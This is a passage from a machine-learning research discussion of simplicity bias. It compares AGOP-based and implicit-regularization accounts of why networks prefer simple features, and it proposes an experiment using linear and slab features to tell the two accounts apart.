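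Several studies find that simplicity bias appears almost immediately in training. In a small convolutional network trained on coloured digits, Yang and colleagues found that colour almost entirely determined the output up to the second epoch. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, in a fixed-kernel regime and under a condition on the features' relative strengths, a spurious feature is learned faster at the start. *Position* (2026) summarizes work in which networks learn differences between class means first, then differences in covariance, then higher-order statistics. It also cautions that the real bias may be toward patterns that are frequent in the training data, and that nature or the way people collect data makes simple patterns frequent.

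In the rich-regime experiments of Morwani and colleagues, by contrast, the effective rank of the first weight matrix fell sharply only toward the end of training. Nobody has measured both timings in one network, but if both held there, the network would come to rely on the simple feature before most of the reweighting. That would be evidence against the AGOP causing this reliance, but not against the AGOP amplifying it. For linear RFMs, *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* describes how the representation changes from round to round with noisy data, but linear models cannot represent slabs.

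Shah and colleagues also started training from a network that already relied on seven-slab features. After training on data that also had a linear feature, the network used the linear feature but still relied partly on the slabs. When they started from an even mixture of this network and a random one, the trained network no longer relied on the slabs at all. The result therefore depends on the path of training, which an account based only on the smallest weights would not predict.

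**Models without gradient descent.** The RFM results on joined images and on the star fit both the implicit regularization and AGOP accounts, because every round combines a minimum-norm kernel fit with reweighting by the AGOP. *Neural Redshift* (Teney and Hartmann, 2024) studied untrained networks with random weights. These networks already tend to compute functions of a particular complexity, which depends on components such as ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalization. Networks built with other components can be biased toward complex functions. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) cites work in which random weights were sampled until the networks fit the training data, and the resulting networks still generalized.

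Part of simplicity bias may therefore come from the architecture, which neither account emphasizes. But these results concern the complexity of whole functions and test accuracy, not the choice between two features that both predict the label. The randomization test would apply equally well to networks found by random sampling.

### An experiment that could decide

No published study appears to test the AGOP and implicit-regularization accounts of simplicity bias against each other. Most existing experiments can't separate them, because the simple feature also has larger class averages, can be fit with smaller weights and often has a larger scale. A better test would vary scale and complexity independently and measure the scale at which each kind of model switches from one feature to the other.

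Each input could have one linear feature, one slab feature with three, five or seven bands, and a few coordinates of noise, all randomly rotated. The slab keeps its size while the linear feature's scale $\gamma$ varies from 0.05 to 20. For every setting, one trains the following models on the same examples:

- two-layer ReLU networks without weight decay, with initial weights from 0.01 to 10 times the standard size;
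- kernel machines before any reweighting, and the same machines after each round of the RFM;
- the two-layer network with the smallest weights that separate the classes, found by linear programming over a fine grid of neuron directions.

The last search is practical only with three or four input coordinates, so the full comparison should use inputs that small. The networks and RFMs can then run in higher dimensions too.

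The randomization test measures how much each model relies on each feature, and the crossover is the scale at which randomizing either feature hurts the model equally. Every model must also be able to learn the slab feature when the linear feature is absent. Otherwise, failing to use the slab feature would not show a preference for the linear one. This requirement limits the number of dimensions. With five or seven slabs, the classes have equal means and variances, so a kernel without reweighting must pick up fourth-degree effects. That takes on the order of $d^4$ examples, or about six million in 50 dimensions and 10,000 in ten.

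The experiment should also vary the number of examples, because the accounts probably make different predictions about its effect. According to *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, with fewer than about $d^2$ examples, an RFM's matrix gives a vanishing share of its weight to quadratic features. An RFM should therefore not use a three-slab feature at those sample sizes. With more data, its first fit can use the slab, and the slab's steeper slopes may then make the reweighting favour it. The smallest-weight solution should not change in this way. Once the sample covers all the bands, that solution does not use a three-slab feature whenever $\gamma$ is above roughly 0.3.

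A crossover in the trained networks that shifts with the number of examples, as the RFM's does, would support the AGOP account. A crossover that stays near the smallest-weight crossover for every number of bands would support implicit regularization. If the crossover depends on initialization size in a way that neither reference model shows, that would suggest that the path of training affects it.

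The linear theory in earlier sections implies that the two reference models could also have the same crossover everywhere. In that case, one would need the intervention suggested for the joined images, which is to use a first layer that cannot stretch one feature more than another. Resetting the singular values of the first weight matrix to a common value after every gradient step would enforce this and still let the network rotate its input.
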